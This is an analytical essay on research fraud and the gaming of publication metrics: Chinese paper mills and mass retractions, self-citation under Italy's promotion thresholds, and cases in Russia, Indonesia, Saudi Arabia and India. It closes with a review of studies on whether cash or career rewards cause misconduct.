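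Richardson, Hong and colleagues report in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* that 46.7% of medical residents surveyed in southwest China in 2022 and 2023 admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write their papers, or writing papers for others. That figure includes both paper mill customers and residents who drafted a paper for the head of their department, so it doesn't show how many bought one. But the survey took place at least two years after the ban on bonuses, when hospital promotions were still a reason to publish.

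### How a paper mill works

A *paper mill* is a business that sells manuscripts, data, authorship or citations. In 2013, reporters for *Science* posed as students and scientists and contacted 27 Chinese agencies, including some they found by searching Baidu for "publish SCI paper". Only five refused to write a paper or arrange authorship.

The mill first gets a manuscript, either by translating a paper already published in Chinese or by paying a graduate student to write a new one around invented or purchased data. One agency told a reporter that it bought data from a national laboratory in Hunan. Mills also like meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies and need no experiments. Between 2003 and 2011, the number of meta-analyses from China grew more than 16 times faster than the number from the United States, though many of the Chinese ones were presumably honest. Mills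 now also run standard analyses on public databases and use AI to write the text around the results, according to *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*.

Next, the mill sells places on the author list. A sales agent for the company Wanfang Huizhi offered to make a *Science* reporter joint first author on a cancer paper for $14,800. Being joint corresponding author as well would bring the price to $26,300, with a deposit due when the journal accepted the paper and the rest on publication. The reporter didn't buy, but the paper came out a few weeks later with a new joint first author. The journal found that four authors had joined and two had left. The authors denied knowing of any payment, and the company denied selling authorship.

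The *Science* reporters found prices from $1,600 to $26,300. More recent prices are lower, at least outside China. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven mills in seven other countries. The median price was $788 to be first author, $676 to be second and $420 to be fifth.

At 2013 prices, few Chinese buyers could have made a profit from the bonus alone. The cheapest place on an author list cost $1,600, while the average bonus for a paper in *PLOS One* that year was $915. A promotion that raises someone's salary for decades is worth far more than the bonus. If most customers bought authorship to get promotions and degrees, banning the bonuses would have removed only a small part of the gain from fraud.

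The mill still has to get the paper past peer review. It can suggest reviewers whose email addresses it secretly controls, or it can recruit the editor. An agency's representative told *Science* that the agency relied on its connections with journals: "To put it simply, we give them money." Richardson, Hong and Abalkina cite a later case in which a mill offered an editor $3,000 for each accepted paper.

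A few such editors can handle a large share of a journal's retracted papers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues examined *PLOS One*, which names the editor who handled each paper. They identified 45 editors who had either accepted unusually many papers that were later retracted or publicly criticised, or had their own papers handled unusually often by editors who did. These 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its papers, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half had also written papers that the journal retracted. Some of this concentration is a result of selecting editors partly by their retractions, though the statistical test allowed for chance.

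Databases sometimes drop a journal they no longer trust, and its new papers then stop counting for promotion. Paper mills respond by moving to other journals. Richardson, Hong and colleagues tracked an agency called ARDA, which listed 14 journals on its website in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped a third of the journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of journals overall. ARDA took some of them off its site and added new ones. The team also looked closely at five journals from ARDA's list and found that more than half of the identifiable authors came from India, Iraq or Indonesia, so the trade isn't confined to China.

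Reused material can expose paper mills. In 2024, the journal *Aging* found that images in a Chinese liver cancer paper overlapped with images in unrelated papers from other institutions, and even showed the same ruler with the same scratches. In August 2026, China's science foundation announced that one of the paper's first authors, a senior hospital doctor, had bought and sold papers and data. The announcement covered 31 cases. *国家自然基金会通报31起科研不端行为，多笔已拨资金被追回* (2026), a report in China Youth Daily (中国青年报), describes several of the others, in which researchers bought data or had a third party submit their papers. Most mill papers probably escape retraction. Richardson, Hong and colleagues found 2,213 papers linked by duplicated images, and journals had retracted only 34% of them.

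### Crystals, *Tumor Biology* and Hindawi

The first large fraud to be exposed involved other researchers in Gao's field, who published in the same journal he used. In December 2009, the editors of *Acta Crystallographica Section E* announced that two groups at Jinggangshan University had fabricated at least 70 crystal structures. The groups had taken measurements from genuine crystals and swapped some of the atoms to create compounds that looked new. The editors detected the fabrications with software that checked whether the structures made chemical sense.

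In April 2017, the publisher Springer retracted 107 papers by Chinese authors from the journal *Tumor Biology* after finding that their reviews came from false email addresses in the names of real researchers. Retraction Watch's *A new record* (2017) adds that some authors may have used an outside editing service that supplied the reviews. China's science ministry then investigated all 521 authors. *From China medical field 107 articles are retracted* (2017) reports that the ministry found 486 of them guilty of misconduct to some degree, with 102 mainly responsible and 70 secondarily responsible. It cleared 11 and was still investigating 24. The fake reviews mean that no independent expert had checked the papers, though they don't prove that the research was fake.

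Hindawi, an open-access publisher, was a much bigger case. After Wiley bought the company, investigations led to mass retractions, mostly in 2022 and 2023. Journals worldwide retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counts 11,486 Hindawi retractions, or 320 for every 10,000 papers it published. Elsevier's rate is 4 per 10,000, though Hindawi's rate partly reflects how thoroughly Wiley investigated. The retraction notices cite problems with the results or conclusions in 92% of cases, the involvement of a third party in 90%, and concerns about peer review in 77%. Authors with Chinese affiliations appear on 87% of the retracted papers but only 28% of Hindawi's total output.

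### China's share of retractions

Estimates of China's share of retractions vary widely because they count different things. Oppenlaender analysed 46,087 retractions from ten publishers between 1997 and early 2026. China-affiliated authors appear on 64.8% of the retracted papers, compared with 16.5% of all those publishers' papers. About 42 in every 10,000 papers with a China-affiliated author were retracted, compared with about 5 in every 10,000 other papers.

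Other figures are lower. China accounts for 52.5% of the country affiliations listed on retracted papers, which Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* wrongly reports as its share of the papers themselves. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) quotes testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that put China's share of retraction notices at about 42%. It also quotes a 2023 analysis in *Nature* that found 23.5 retractions per 10,000 papers for China, behind Saudi Arabia at 30.6. Including retracted conference papers from the IEEE, an engineering society, raises China's rate in that analysis to at least 30.

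Much of the disagreement comes from two publishers. Hindawi and the IEEE account for nearly two-thirds of the Chinese retractions in Oppenlaender's data, and without them China's share falls from 65% to about 44%. Most of the IEEE's notices give little or no reason for the retraction. At Elsevier, the largest of the ten publishers, China accounts for 33% of the retractions and 18% of the output. China is overrepresented in almost every comparison, but the highest figures depend heavily on a few mass retractions.

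### What the retracted papers cost

In September 2026, Shaoxiong Brian Xu and Guangwei Hu published an estimate of how much Chinese public money was spent on retracted papers. They matched a list of suspected predatory journals, which charge authors but barely check their work, against the Retraction Watch database, and found 129 retracted papers by authors at Chinese institutions. Of these, 82 named a Chinese funder. The journals' fees for those papers averaged about $3,000. Xu and Hu multiplied this average by 2,248, the number of open-access papers from 2011 to 2025 that credited China's main science foundation and were later retracted. The result was $6.75 million, roughly the cost of a hundred ordinary grants.

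*2000多篇论文撤稿，浪费数千万经费* (中国新闻周刊, China Newsweek, 2026) explains why the figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because authors may have got discounts or paid from other funds, and because it uses fees from the time of the study, which may have been higher than when the papers came out. It could be too low because reputable journals often charge more than predatory ones, and because it leaves out salaries, equipment and materials. Xu calls the study exploratory and its sample small.

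Even if the total is about right, it is tiny compared with what Chinese authors pay in open-access fees, which came to about $909 million in 2024 alone according to 虎嗅网's *两千多篇撤稿浪费数百万美元经费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The research behind the papers must have cost far more than the fees, but nobody has a good estimate of that cost.

### The growth of Chinese science

Chinese science grew under the same system, from 13,134 papers in Web of Science in 1995 to 232,070 in 2013. In 2016, by the US National Science Foundation's count, China overtook the United States in papers published.

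Quan and colleagues credit the bonuses with some of this growth, but they didn't test whether universities that paid more also published more. Growth on this scale can be explained without bonuses, because research spending grew even faster. China's spending on research and development rose about 34-fold between 1995 and 2013, while its papers rose about 18-fold, so the number of papers per million dollars fell from 2.5 to 1.3. The comparison is rough, since much of that spending is on work that nobody intends to publish and the figures ignore inflation.

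Quality was slower to improve. Scientific American's *Low Quality Studies Belie Hype about Research Boom in China*, from 2018, reports that Chinese papers from the decade to 2017 averaged 9.4 citations, against 11.8 worldwide. The comparison probably makes Chinese papers look slightly worse than they were, because more of them were recent and had less time to be cited.

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy reported in 2022 that China had passed the United States in the most-cited 1% of papers. China accounted for about 27% of those published from 2018 to 2020, and the United States for 25%. Citations can be gamed too, and Chinese researchers now do a lot of the citing, but it's hard to believe that gaming alone explains a rise this large.

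The retraction figures are also consistent with a great deal of real work. Journals have retracted 42 of every 10,000 Chinese papers, or about 0.4%. Even if they had caught only one fraudulent paper in twenty, more than 90% of the papers would not be fraudulent. It is harder to say how many of those were worth doing, since all 279 of Gao's papers could be among them.

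## Citation targets and university rankings in other countries

Chinese universities mostly paid researchers to publish papers, and the fraud that followed mostly involved buying and selling papers. Other countries have tied careers and budgets to citations or university rankings, and the gaming there took other forms. These targets can be gamed by scientists citing themselves or by universities adding famous names to their staff lists.

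### Italy's promotion thresholds

Italian academic hiring was notorious for favouritism long before anyone accused Italian scientists of padding their reference lists. Governments kept changing the rules for filling university posts, with little success. In 2010 parliament turned to quantitative measures, requiring anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to get a national qualification, the *Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale* (ASN), before applying to a university.

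Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, explain how this worked in the sciences. A new national agency calculated each candidate's article count, citation count and h-index, and candidates normally had to pass the threshold on at least two of the three. The first thresholds were the medians for people already in the job, so a candidate for full professor had to beat half of the existing ones. A committee of five then made the final decision. The agency included self-citations in its counts, so candidates could raise two of their three numbers by citing their own work.

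Researchers can also form a citation club, whose members cite one another instead of themselves. To catch both tactics, Baccini and colleagues measured citations within whole countries. They count a citation as a country self-citation if the citing paper and the cited paper have at least one author country in common, and define

inwardness = (country self-citations ÷ all citations to the country's papers) × 100

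Some inwardness is normal, since scientists build on work they know, and large countries have more of their own papers to cite. A sudden rise in one country is more suspicious. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% for papers published in 2000 to 30.7% for papers published in 2016, moving it from sixth to second among the eleven rich countries compared.

| Rise in inwardness, in percentage points | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
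|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| United States | 0.1 | 2.9 |

In the second period, Italy had the largest rise in inwardness in 23 of 27 research fields. The first thresholds came out in 2012, but they could still have affected the figures from around 2010, when the acceleration began, because a citation written in 2013 to a 2010 paper counts towards the 2010 figure. International collaboration also raises inwardness, but Italy's collaboration didn't grow unusually fast. Baccini and colleagues couldn't rule out that Italian researchers had moved into narrower specialities, though it would be odd for that to happen in nearly every field at once, and only in Italy.

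### The dispute over the size of the Italian effect

*The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) criticizes inwardness as a measure. If an Italian and an American write a paper together, every citation it receives from an American paper counts as an Italian self-citation. Inwardness can rise while self-citations are falling, as long as citations from abroad fall faster. The measure also covers people the thresholds didn't apply to, such as company researchers and historians.

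They instead followed 15,037 science professors and counted only each professor's citations to their own papers from the previous eight years. The average rose from 1.74 self-citations per paper in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. Some of this increase has innocent causes, such as having more earlier papers to cite. After adjusting for the number of earlier papers, the number of co-authors, specialisation and several other factors, they put the rise at 9.5%, or about one extra self-citation for every six papers relative to the 2008–2012 average.

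The rise was not the same for everyone:

| Position after the 2012 round | What more citations could bring | Rise in self-citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professor, not qualified | Passing a later round | 15.0% |
| Full professor | A seat on a qualifying committee, which had its own thresholds | 9.9% |
| Assistant professor, qualified for the next rank | Qualifying later as full professor | 4.2% |
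| Associate professor, qualified as full professor | Nothing further from the scheme | 3.3% |

This table is probably the best evidence in the Italian case. Any general change in citing habits should have affected all four groups, yet the professors who still had to qualify increased their self-citation several times as much as those who already had. The comparison is imperfect because the unqualified professors started with the lowest rate, so some of their rise may have been catching up, and because full professors increased theirs more than one would expect of people already at the top rank.

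Abramo and colleagues also stress that 41% of professors didn't increase their self-citation, and that only 22 of about 14,000 had an extreme jump. I don't find the 41% reassuring, because individual rates fluctuate, and a large share of professors would have shown no increase even without any reform. But the rarity of extreme jumps does suggest that many people either padded their citations a little or became more careful to credit their own work, though we can't tell which from the data.

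The agency also recalculated the thresholds for each round, so a general rise in self-citation would push them up, leaving most candidates no better off and putting those who hadn't joined in at a disadvantage. Abramo and colleagues still oppose excluding self-citations from the count, because that would discard about ten legitimate ones for each extra one that followed the reform. They also cite, as a benefit of the reform, Abramo and D'Angelo's earlier finding that far fewer unproductive academics became professors after it.

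D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the rise in self-citations*, went further and concluded that self-citation among Italy's top scientists was not a significant problem. But they used a list of the world's 100,000 most-cited researchers, who had little trouble passing the thresholds.

In *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, Baccini and Petrovich (2023) identify a flaw in an earlier study by Baccini's team. Papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect citations, while papers from 2016 had only one, and self-citations tend to arrive early. Suppose a country's papers get 40% of their first-year citations from home, but only 30% of their citations over 17 years. Inwardness then appears to rise from 30% to 40% even though nobody has changed how they cite. When Baccini and Petrovich gave every paper two years to collect citations, they found that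 country self-citation had fallen in most countries, contrary to the general rise in the 2019 figures. Italy still diverged from the other rich countries from 2010, and by the end of the period it had the highest country self-citation rate in the group.

On 7 July 2026 Italy's Chamber of Deputies gave final approval to a law that abolishes the qualification and lets candidates self-certify instead. According to Il Post's *È stata approvata la riforma dei concorsi universitari proposta dal governo* (2026), the government wanted to reduce nepotism and the surplus of qualified candidates, some of whom had come to see the qualification as a right to a post. Self-citation had little to do with the decision. Critics, including 144 scientific societies, expect more nepotism, because universities will be freer to design competitions for a favoured candidate.

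Much depends on decrees that the ministry has yet to write. In July it agreed to prepare the guidelines for them with the national anti-corruption authority (il Giornale, *Università, MUR-ANAC firmano protocollo per trasparenza nei concorsi e reclutamento*, 2026). *Reclutamento universitario* (Ciavarella and Cacucciolo, 2026) argues that having experts actually read a few of a candidate's works matters more than thresholds. Such reading would remove the reason to pad reference lists, but it relies on the judgement of the same professors whose favouritism led Italy to adopt thresholds.

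### How close the reward is to the researcher

Baccini and Petrovich compared 50 countries and found twelve with unusual trends in self-citation: Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. All twelve had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications or citations. Malaysia's plan for 2007–2010, for example, measured the quality of publications by the percentage of staff with at least 100 citations, and self-citation rose in the following years.

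Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Sweden also use citations to evaluate their universities, but don't have unusual trends. Baccini and Petrovich think this is because the reward reaches individual scientists less directly than in Italy. Italian scientists couldn't get promoted without the qualification, whereas in Sweden an extra citation barely changes the formula that funds the whole university.

This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern among Italian professors, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Baccini and Petrovich looked closely at policies only in the countries they had already identified as unusual, and many governments have rewarded publications in some form since 2000. They acknowledge that they can't trace the steps from a policy to an individual's citations, or show that all of the extra self-citation was opportunistic.

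### Russia and Indonesia: any indexed outlet will do

In May 2012, President Putin signed a decree calling for Russia's share of papers in Web of Science to reach 2.44% by 2015. A related programme, Project 5-100, aimed to get at least five Russian universities into the top hundred of the world rankings by 2020. The programme's council looked at each university's publications and citations in Web of Science and Scopus, and universities passed the pressure on to their staff through bonuses and new promotion criteria.

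Russian output rose considerably. Baccini and Petrovich cite research that found a simultaneous rise in Russian citations to Russian work in conference proceedings, and repeated complaints about predatory journals, plagiarism and paper mills. Russia's self-citation rate had been falling but then rose. From 1996 to 2019, Russian authors' citations to their own work averaged 34% of all citations to Russian papers, a share exceeded only in Iran and Ukraine.

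Conference proceedings suit this kind of target well because the databases index many of them, and a short conference paper can add as much to the count as a major article. Some of the growth was surely real research, and some was probably work that Russians would previously have published in journals the databases didn't cover. The programme ended in 2020 without putting any of its universities in the overall top hundred of the main world rankings. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine and Clarivate's withdrawal from Russia, the government suspended its requirements for publications in Web of Science and Scopus. It did so because of war and sanctions, so the suspension is weak evidence that officials had concluded the target was a bad one.

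Indonesia introduced similar incentives after a 2012 higher education law. Academics could earn cash, allowances and promotion by publishing in journals indexed by Scopus, and doctoral students had to publish internationally before they could graduate. In a survey that Baccini and Petrovich cite, academics treated any indexed journal as sufficient, whatever its quality, and looked for the easiest, fastest and cheapest ones. Indonesian research output also shifted markedly towards conference proceedings.

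In 2017, Indonesia's research ministry introduced SINTA, an index that combined papers, citations and the h-index into one score for use in grants, promotions and salary negotiations. Several of the top scorers had published many papers in weak journals, cited themselves excessively or joined networks of scientists who cited one another. In both Indonesia and Italy, one tactic could raise several indicators because they drew on the same papers and citations. This weakens the case for using several indicators, which experts often recommend because it is harder to game them all. Averaging several AI benchmarks would likewise give a government little protection against gaming if the same practice questions helped with all of them.

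### Saudi Arabia: buying the address

University rankings credit the institution named on a paper or a staff list. Around 2007, Saudi universities began a campaign to improve their rankings by funding research chairs and prominent foreign scientists. Many also tied salaries and promotions to publications and citations.

The most controversial tactic was hiring scientists part-time from Clarivate's list of Highly Cited Researchers, which names those with an exceptional number of heavily cited papers. The Shanghai ranking bases 20% of a university's score on how many of its researchers are on the list. In 2011, *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah was offering part-time contracts to highly cited scientists abroad and asking them to add the university to their entries on the list. The scientists had to spend only a few weeks a year on campus.

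The Shanghai ranking later counted only a researcher's main affiliation, so universities paying for affiliations to raise their rank had to be listed as the main one. In 2023, the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that scientists working in Spain had accepted money to name a Saudi university as their main employer.

These scientists' papers and citations could be genuine, and some of the contracts led to real collaboration, but it was misleading to suggest that the work belonged to a Saudi university. A country could make the same mistake with AI if it counted a model as domestic because a local company had put its name on it.

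Measures of self-citation are bad at detecting bought affiliations. Saudi Arabia's trend was unusual, but its average level of country self-citation was 26%, well below Italy's 33%. Its share of papers with a foreign co-author may be more informative. At 64%, it was the highest of the 50 countries. That is consistent with universities buying affiliations, but also with a small, rich research system that recruits abroad.

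Clarivate excluded about 550 candidates from its Highly Cited Researchers list in 2022, more than 1,000 in 2023 and more than 2,000 in 2024, based on signs such as excessive self-citation and implausibly high output. As with retractions, the increase is partly due to stricter checks. The checks mainly cover how researchers got their citations, so a scientist who earned them honestly and then sold an affiliation could still pass.

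### India: a college that cites itself

India's education ministry has published a national ranking of universities and colleges since 2016, and publications and citations contribute to the score. In 2023, *Science* and Retraction Watch reported on a highly ranked dental college in Chennai that published an extraordinary number of papers. The college had undergraduates write short research papers as part of their exams, and its papers cited one another unusually often.

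The reward here went to the institution, and the self-citation consisted of its members citing each other. If one student cites another student's paper, the college gains a citation but neither student has cited himself, so a check for self-citation by individual authors would miss most of this.

National figures don't establish how common it is. Baccini and Petrovich use two measures of country self-citation: a broad one, which is essentially inwardness, and a narrow one, which counts only authors who cite themselves. The gap between the two has grown in India. Baccini and Petrovich interpret this as a possible sign of rising international influence, because the broad measure includes citations from the countries of foreign co-authors.

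That interpretation is doubtful. Only 17% of India's papers have foreign co-authors, the lowest share of the 50 countries, yet its gap averages 11 percentage points. Switzerland's share is 60%, and its gap is only 4 points. Most of India's gap therefore probably comes from Indian researchers citing other Indian researchers. This is mostly normal in a large and growing research system, but it would also include citations within a college or a citation club.

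In 2025, the national ranking began to deduct marks for retracted papers. This gives universities a reason to care about what their staff publish. But a university can also protect its rank by discouraging complaints or resisting retractions, and one that investigates its staff thoroughly could rank below one that doesn't.

### How common this is

In *Predatory publishing in Scopus*, Macháček and Srholec (2022) found that Scopus covered 324 suspected predatory journals, which had published about 164,000 articles between 2015 and 2017. In Kazakhstan and Indonesia, around 17% of articles were in these journals, while some countries had none. The problem was worst in middle-income countries with large research sectors, especially in Asia and North Africa.

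The list of suspect journals came from Jeffrey Beall, an American librarian whose judgements publishers have often disputed. The journal *Scientometrics* retracted an earlier version of the article over its reliance on Beall's list, and another journal then published a revised version. The percentages are best read as the share of articles in journals with a poor reputation. Some of those articles are sound, and the journals may have misled the people who wrote them.

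*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis, 2026) compared 9,431 pairs of researchers with similar fields and productivity. One researcher in each pair published mainly in the least influential quarter of journals, the other mainly in the most influential quarter. Researchers in the less influential journals cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often, but both rates were tiny, at 0.4% and 0.06%. Their self-citation rate was 2.8%, against 1.1% for the others. Small specialities may naturally have both minor journals and few people to cite, so these differences don't prove gaming. Spanakis and colleagues also flagged 277 researchers with extreme patterns, nearly all from the less influential journals, but were careful not to accuse them of misconduct.

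In *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025), Lokman Meho, an information scientist at the American University of Beirut, examined 18 universities in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, chosen from the thousand that publish the most. Their output had surged, by as much as 965%, while the share of papers on which their own staff were first or corresponding author had fallen sharply. When a university builds up its own laboratories, that share should rise, or at least not fall much. A sharp fall suggests that the university is attaching its name to research led elsewhere.

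Meho chose these 18 universities because they looked extreme, so they don't show how common this behavior is. He also proposed a Research Integrity Risk Index, which scores universities on their retraction rate and how much they publish in journals that the databases have since dropped. The index is useful for deciding which universities to investigate first, but universities could game it too if penalties depended on it.

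| Country | Target | Response | Check and its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Thresholds for articles, citations and h-index | A modest, widespread rise in self-citation | Committees judged candidates who passed, but the agency counted self-citations; abolished in 2026 |
| Russia | Share of indexed papers; five universities in the world top hundred | More papers, including in proceedings and predatory journals | Databases drop bad journals, but only after they have published many papers |
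| Indonesia | Indexed papers; a combined score for papers, citations and h-index | Cheap indexed outlets, self-citation and citation networks | Several indicators, but based on the same papers and citations |
| Saudi Arabia | World rankings that count highly cited staff | Payments to foreign scientists for their affiliation | Clarivate screens citations, which may be genuine even if the affiliation is not |
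| India | A national ranking that counts papers and citations | Mass publication and self-citation within a college | Lost marks for retractions, which depend on detection |

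## Whether the rewards caused the fraud

Gaming came after rewards in China, Italy, Indonesia and elsewhere, but that order doesn't prove the rewards caused it. Many of these countries were also expanding their research quickly, with inexperienced supervisors and few ways to investigate misconduct, and these conditions might have produced fraud even without the rewards. To separate these explanations, researchers have compared countries with different rewards, and different researchers within one country. The results differ for cash, promotion and university funding.

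### Cash, careers and submissions to *Science*

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) used the records of the journal *Science* to test whether rewards change what researchers do. Researchers submitted 110,870 papers between 2000 and 2009, and the journal accepted 7.3% of them. Eleven of the 30 countries studied introduced a government policy to reward publication during those years. The paper compared each country's numbers before and after its policy, adjusting for its spending on university research and for trends that affected every country.

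| New reward | Countries | Submissions | Papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for each paper | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% |
| Salary or promotion | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |
| Funding for the university | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% |

A researcher loses little by sending a weak paper to *Science*, so a large bonus can make it worth submitting even when acceptance is unlikely. The submission figures fit this explanation well. The publication figures are much less certain, and only the 34% rise is clearly more than chance. For cash, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 46% to a rise of about 78%. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) reported that cash had "no effect on publication success", which is a stronger claim than the data support. It also linked the career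 result to the tenure system in the United States and Canada, although the estimate came only from Germany and Spain.

A bigger problem is that Franzoni and colleagues dated China's cash policy to 2001, although some Chinese universities had been paying bonuses since the 1990s. That date also leaves only one year of data from before the policy. The estimate for cash may therefore mostly reflect how fast Chinese science grew in the 2000s. In one check, they adjusted for each country's total output of papers instead of its research spending, and also for foreign collaboration and the make-up of the journal's editorial board. The effect of cash on submissions fell to 28%, and the effect of career rewards disappeared.

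The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test for causality. One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen suggested that some deeper pressure on scientists might explain both the bonuses and the submissions, which is hard to rule out with only three countries. Even if the bonuses did cause the submissions, that wouldn't show that they caused fraud, because sending *Science* a paper it is very unlikely to accept isn't fraud.

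### Retracted papers and duplicated images

Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) looked at fraud more directly in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*. They compared 611 papers that journals had retracted in 2010 and 2011 with the papers printed just before and after them in the same journals. This removes most differences between fields, and between strict and lax journals. They did the same for 2,226 corrected papers. Retractions usually follow misconduct, whereas authors mostly publish corrections voluntarily and gain little from them. A cause of fraud should therefore make retractions more likely, but not corrections.

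Retractions were more likely in countries that paid authors cash for publications. They were no more likely, and in some analyses less likely, where careers or university funding depended on publications. The United States, Denmark and Norway, which have legal procedures for handling misconduct, had fewer retractions. Early-career researchers had more retractions. Productive researchers who published in prestigious journals had fewer retractions and more corrections, which Fanelli and colleagues took as evidence that pressure to publish is not a major cause of misconduct.

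That inference is weaker than it looks, because researchers who publish easily in good journals have already met the target, so the pressure is on those who haven't.

The cash result is also fragile. It was statistically significant when the analysis focused on last authors, who usually run the laboratory, but not when it focused on first authors. Most Chinese bonus policies paid only the first author, so a direct effect of the money should be clearest among first authors. Fanelli and colleagues attribute such differences to more precise data on last authors, who have usually published more.

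The results on misconduct policies are also odd. Countries that left misconduct to individual institutions, such as India and Poland, had fewer retractions. Countries with national policies that lacked legal force, such as China and Britain, showed no clear difference. If policies worked mainly by deterring fraud, national policies should do at least as well as local ones. Perhaps some institutions investigate so little that few of their fraudulent papers are retracted.

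Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018) avoided relying on retractions in *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* by using papers that three of them had inspected one by one. Those three had found duplicated images in 346 of 8,138 *PLOS One* papers. In 83 of these, the same picture appeared twice unchanged, probably by mistake. In the other 263, somebody had shifted, rotated or altered it. Fanelli and colleagues compared these 263 with clean papers from the same journal and period.

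The risk was again higher in the countries that paid cash, and lower where the rewards were careers or university funding. But the odds for Indian authors were about five times those for American authors, compared with three to five times for Chinese authors, and India wasn't on the list of countries that paid cash. These studies therefore give no grounds for attributing India's higher odds to national bonuses. Fanelli and colleagues also warn that the bonuses may not have prompted the duplications, and may only reflect what some research communities value.

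### Comparing researchers in the same country

Comparisons between countries always mix the effects of rewards with those of culture, money and law. *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country* (Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues, 2022) therefore matched 293 of the papers with clean ones whose first authors worked in the same country. In China and South Korea, manipulated images were more common among prolific researchers early in their careers and at universities that ranked low internationally. In the other countries, these factors made no clear difference, and highly cited authors were less likely to publish manipulated images.

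Bonuses could explain this, since ordinary Chinese universities paid the most and junior researchers had the least reputation to lose. It could also be that low-ranked universities supervise junior staff badly, or that researchers in rich countries manipulate images in ways that are harder to spot. Image duplication isn't proof of fraud either. Fanelli and colleagues cite investigations at two other journals that found deliberate deception in only about 3% to 4% of the papers with duplicated images.

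The same data allowed a closer test of whether larger bonuses led to more fraud. Quan and colleagues had found that ordinary Chinese universities paid about four times as much for a *PLOS One* paper as the top 39. When Fanelli and colleagues sorted the Chinese authors by the official tier of their university, the odds of a manipulated image were 43% higher in the middle tier and 23% higher in the bottom tier than in the top tier. Both differences could easily be due to chance. There is no good evidence so far that fraud rose with the size of the bonus, though a larger sample might show a real effect.

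These studies class China as a country that pays cash for papers, and Germany, Spain and the United States as countries that reward papers with career advancement. But Chinese promotions, doctorates and hospital posts also depended on indexed papers, and were usually worth far more than the bonus. Of the 146 papers with duplicated images that the 2022 study counted from cash-paying countries, 136 came from China. The apparent effect of cash could just as well be an effect of promoting people by counting their papers, so the studies can't rule out career rewards as a cause.

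### What researchers say about their motives

Interviews can help identify which rewards people had in mind. The sociologists Zhang Xinqu and Wang Peng interviewed staff at three elite Chinese universities, according to the University of Marburg's *Elite researchers in China say they had ‘no choice’* (2024). They spoke to 30 academics and five students (Enago's *Researchers from Elite Institutions in China Admit Committing Research Misconduct*). Some admitted to falsifying data, plagiarizing, using students' work without giving them authorship, and bribing journal editors.

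In Semafor's *Chinese scientists admit to faking research over institutional pressure* (2024), the scientists blamed their fraud on the fear of losing their jobs. The article describes how a government programme launched in 2015 pushed universities to climb the global rankings by publishing more in international journals. One faculty head reportedly told academics who missed their publication targets to "leave as soon as possible".

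Other Chinese scientists objected that the sample was small and the picture too negative. It's also natural for people who have cheated to blame the system, and the interviews can't show why colleagues under the same pressure stayed honest. *The Chinese Dilemma of Research Misconduct* (2026), based on interviews with 14 academics at two leading Shanghai universities, attributes misconduct partly to performance evaluation, but also to hierarchy, weak regulation and *guanxi* (personal connections).

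Surveys elsewhere have found similar results, with similar problems. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* surveyed 244 researchers in Ethiopia. Those who reported publication pressure had roughly three times the odds of admitting to misconduct, but the margin of error ran from almost no difference to a tenfold one. People who have cheated may also be more likely to report having been under pressure.

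### The Australian dispute

Rewards could also make research worse without causing fraud. The best-known argument about this concerns Australia, where the federal government began distributing some university research funding by publication counts in 1995. From 1995 to 2000, a new paper was worth $761 to $1,061 to a university, presumably in Australian dollars, according to LabOnline's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*.

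*Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that the country's share of papers in the Science Citation Index had risen by 25% in a decade, mainly through papers in journals with lower impact factors. Its rank for citation impact among 11 rich countries had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler blamed universities' practice of distributing money by paper counts, "with little attention paid to the impact or quality of that output" (quoted in Martin, 2017, *When social scientists disagree*).

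Australia was a standard example of perverse incentives until van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*, repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series. They found that Australia's share of the world's papers and the quality of its research had both increased. They couldn't find good evidence for the decline Butler reported, even when they reconstructed her data, and concluded that if the funding had any effect on quality, it was positive.

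The dates fit Butler's explanation poorly, because the fall from sixth to tenth place came before the 1995 formula. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) recounts her reply that universities knew about the change in advance and had already begun to respond. This is possible, but it makes her explanation hard to test, since a decline at almost any time in the early 1990s would fit it. She also pointed out that Australians had published more in high-impact journals too, though the growth was slower than in other journals.

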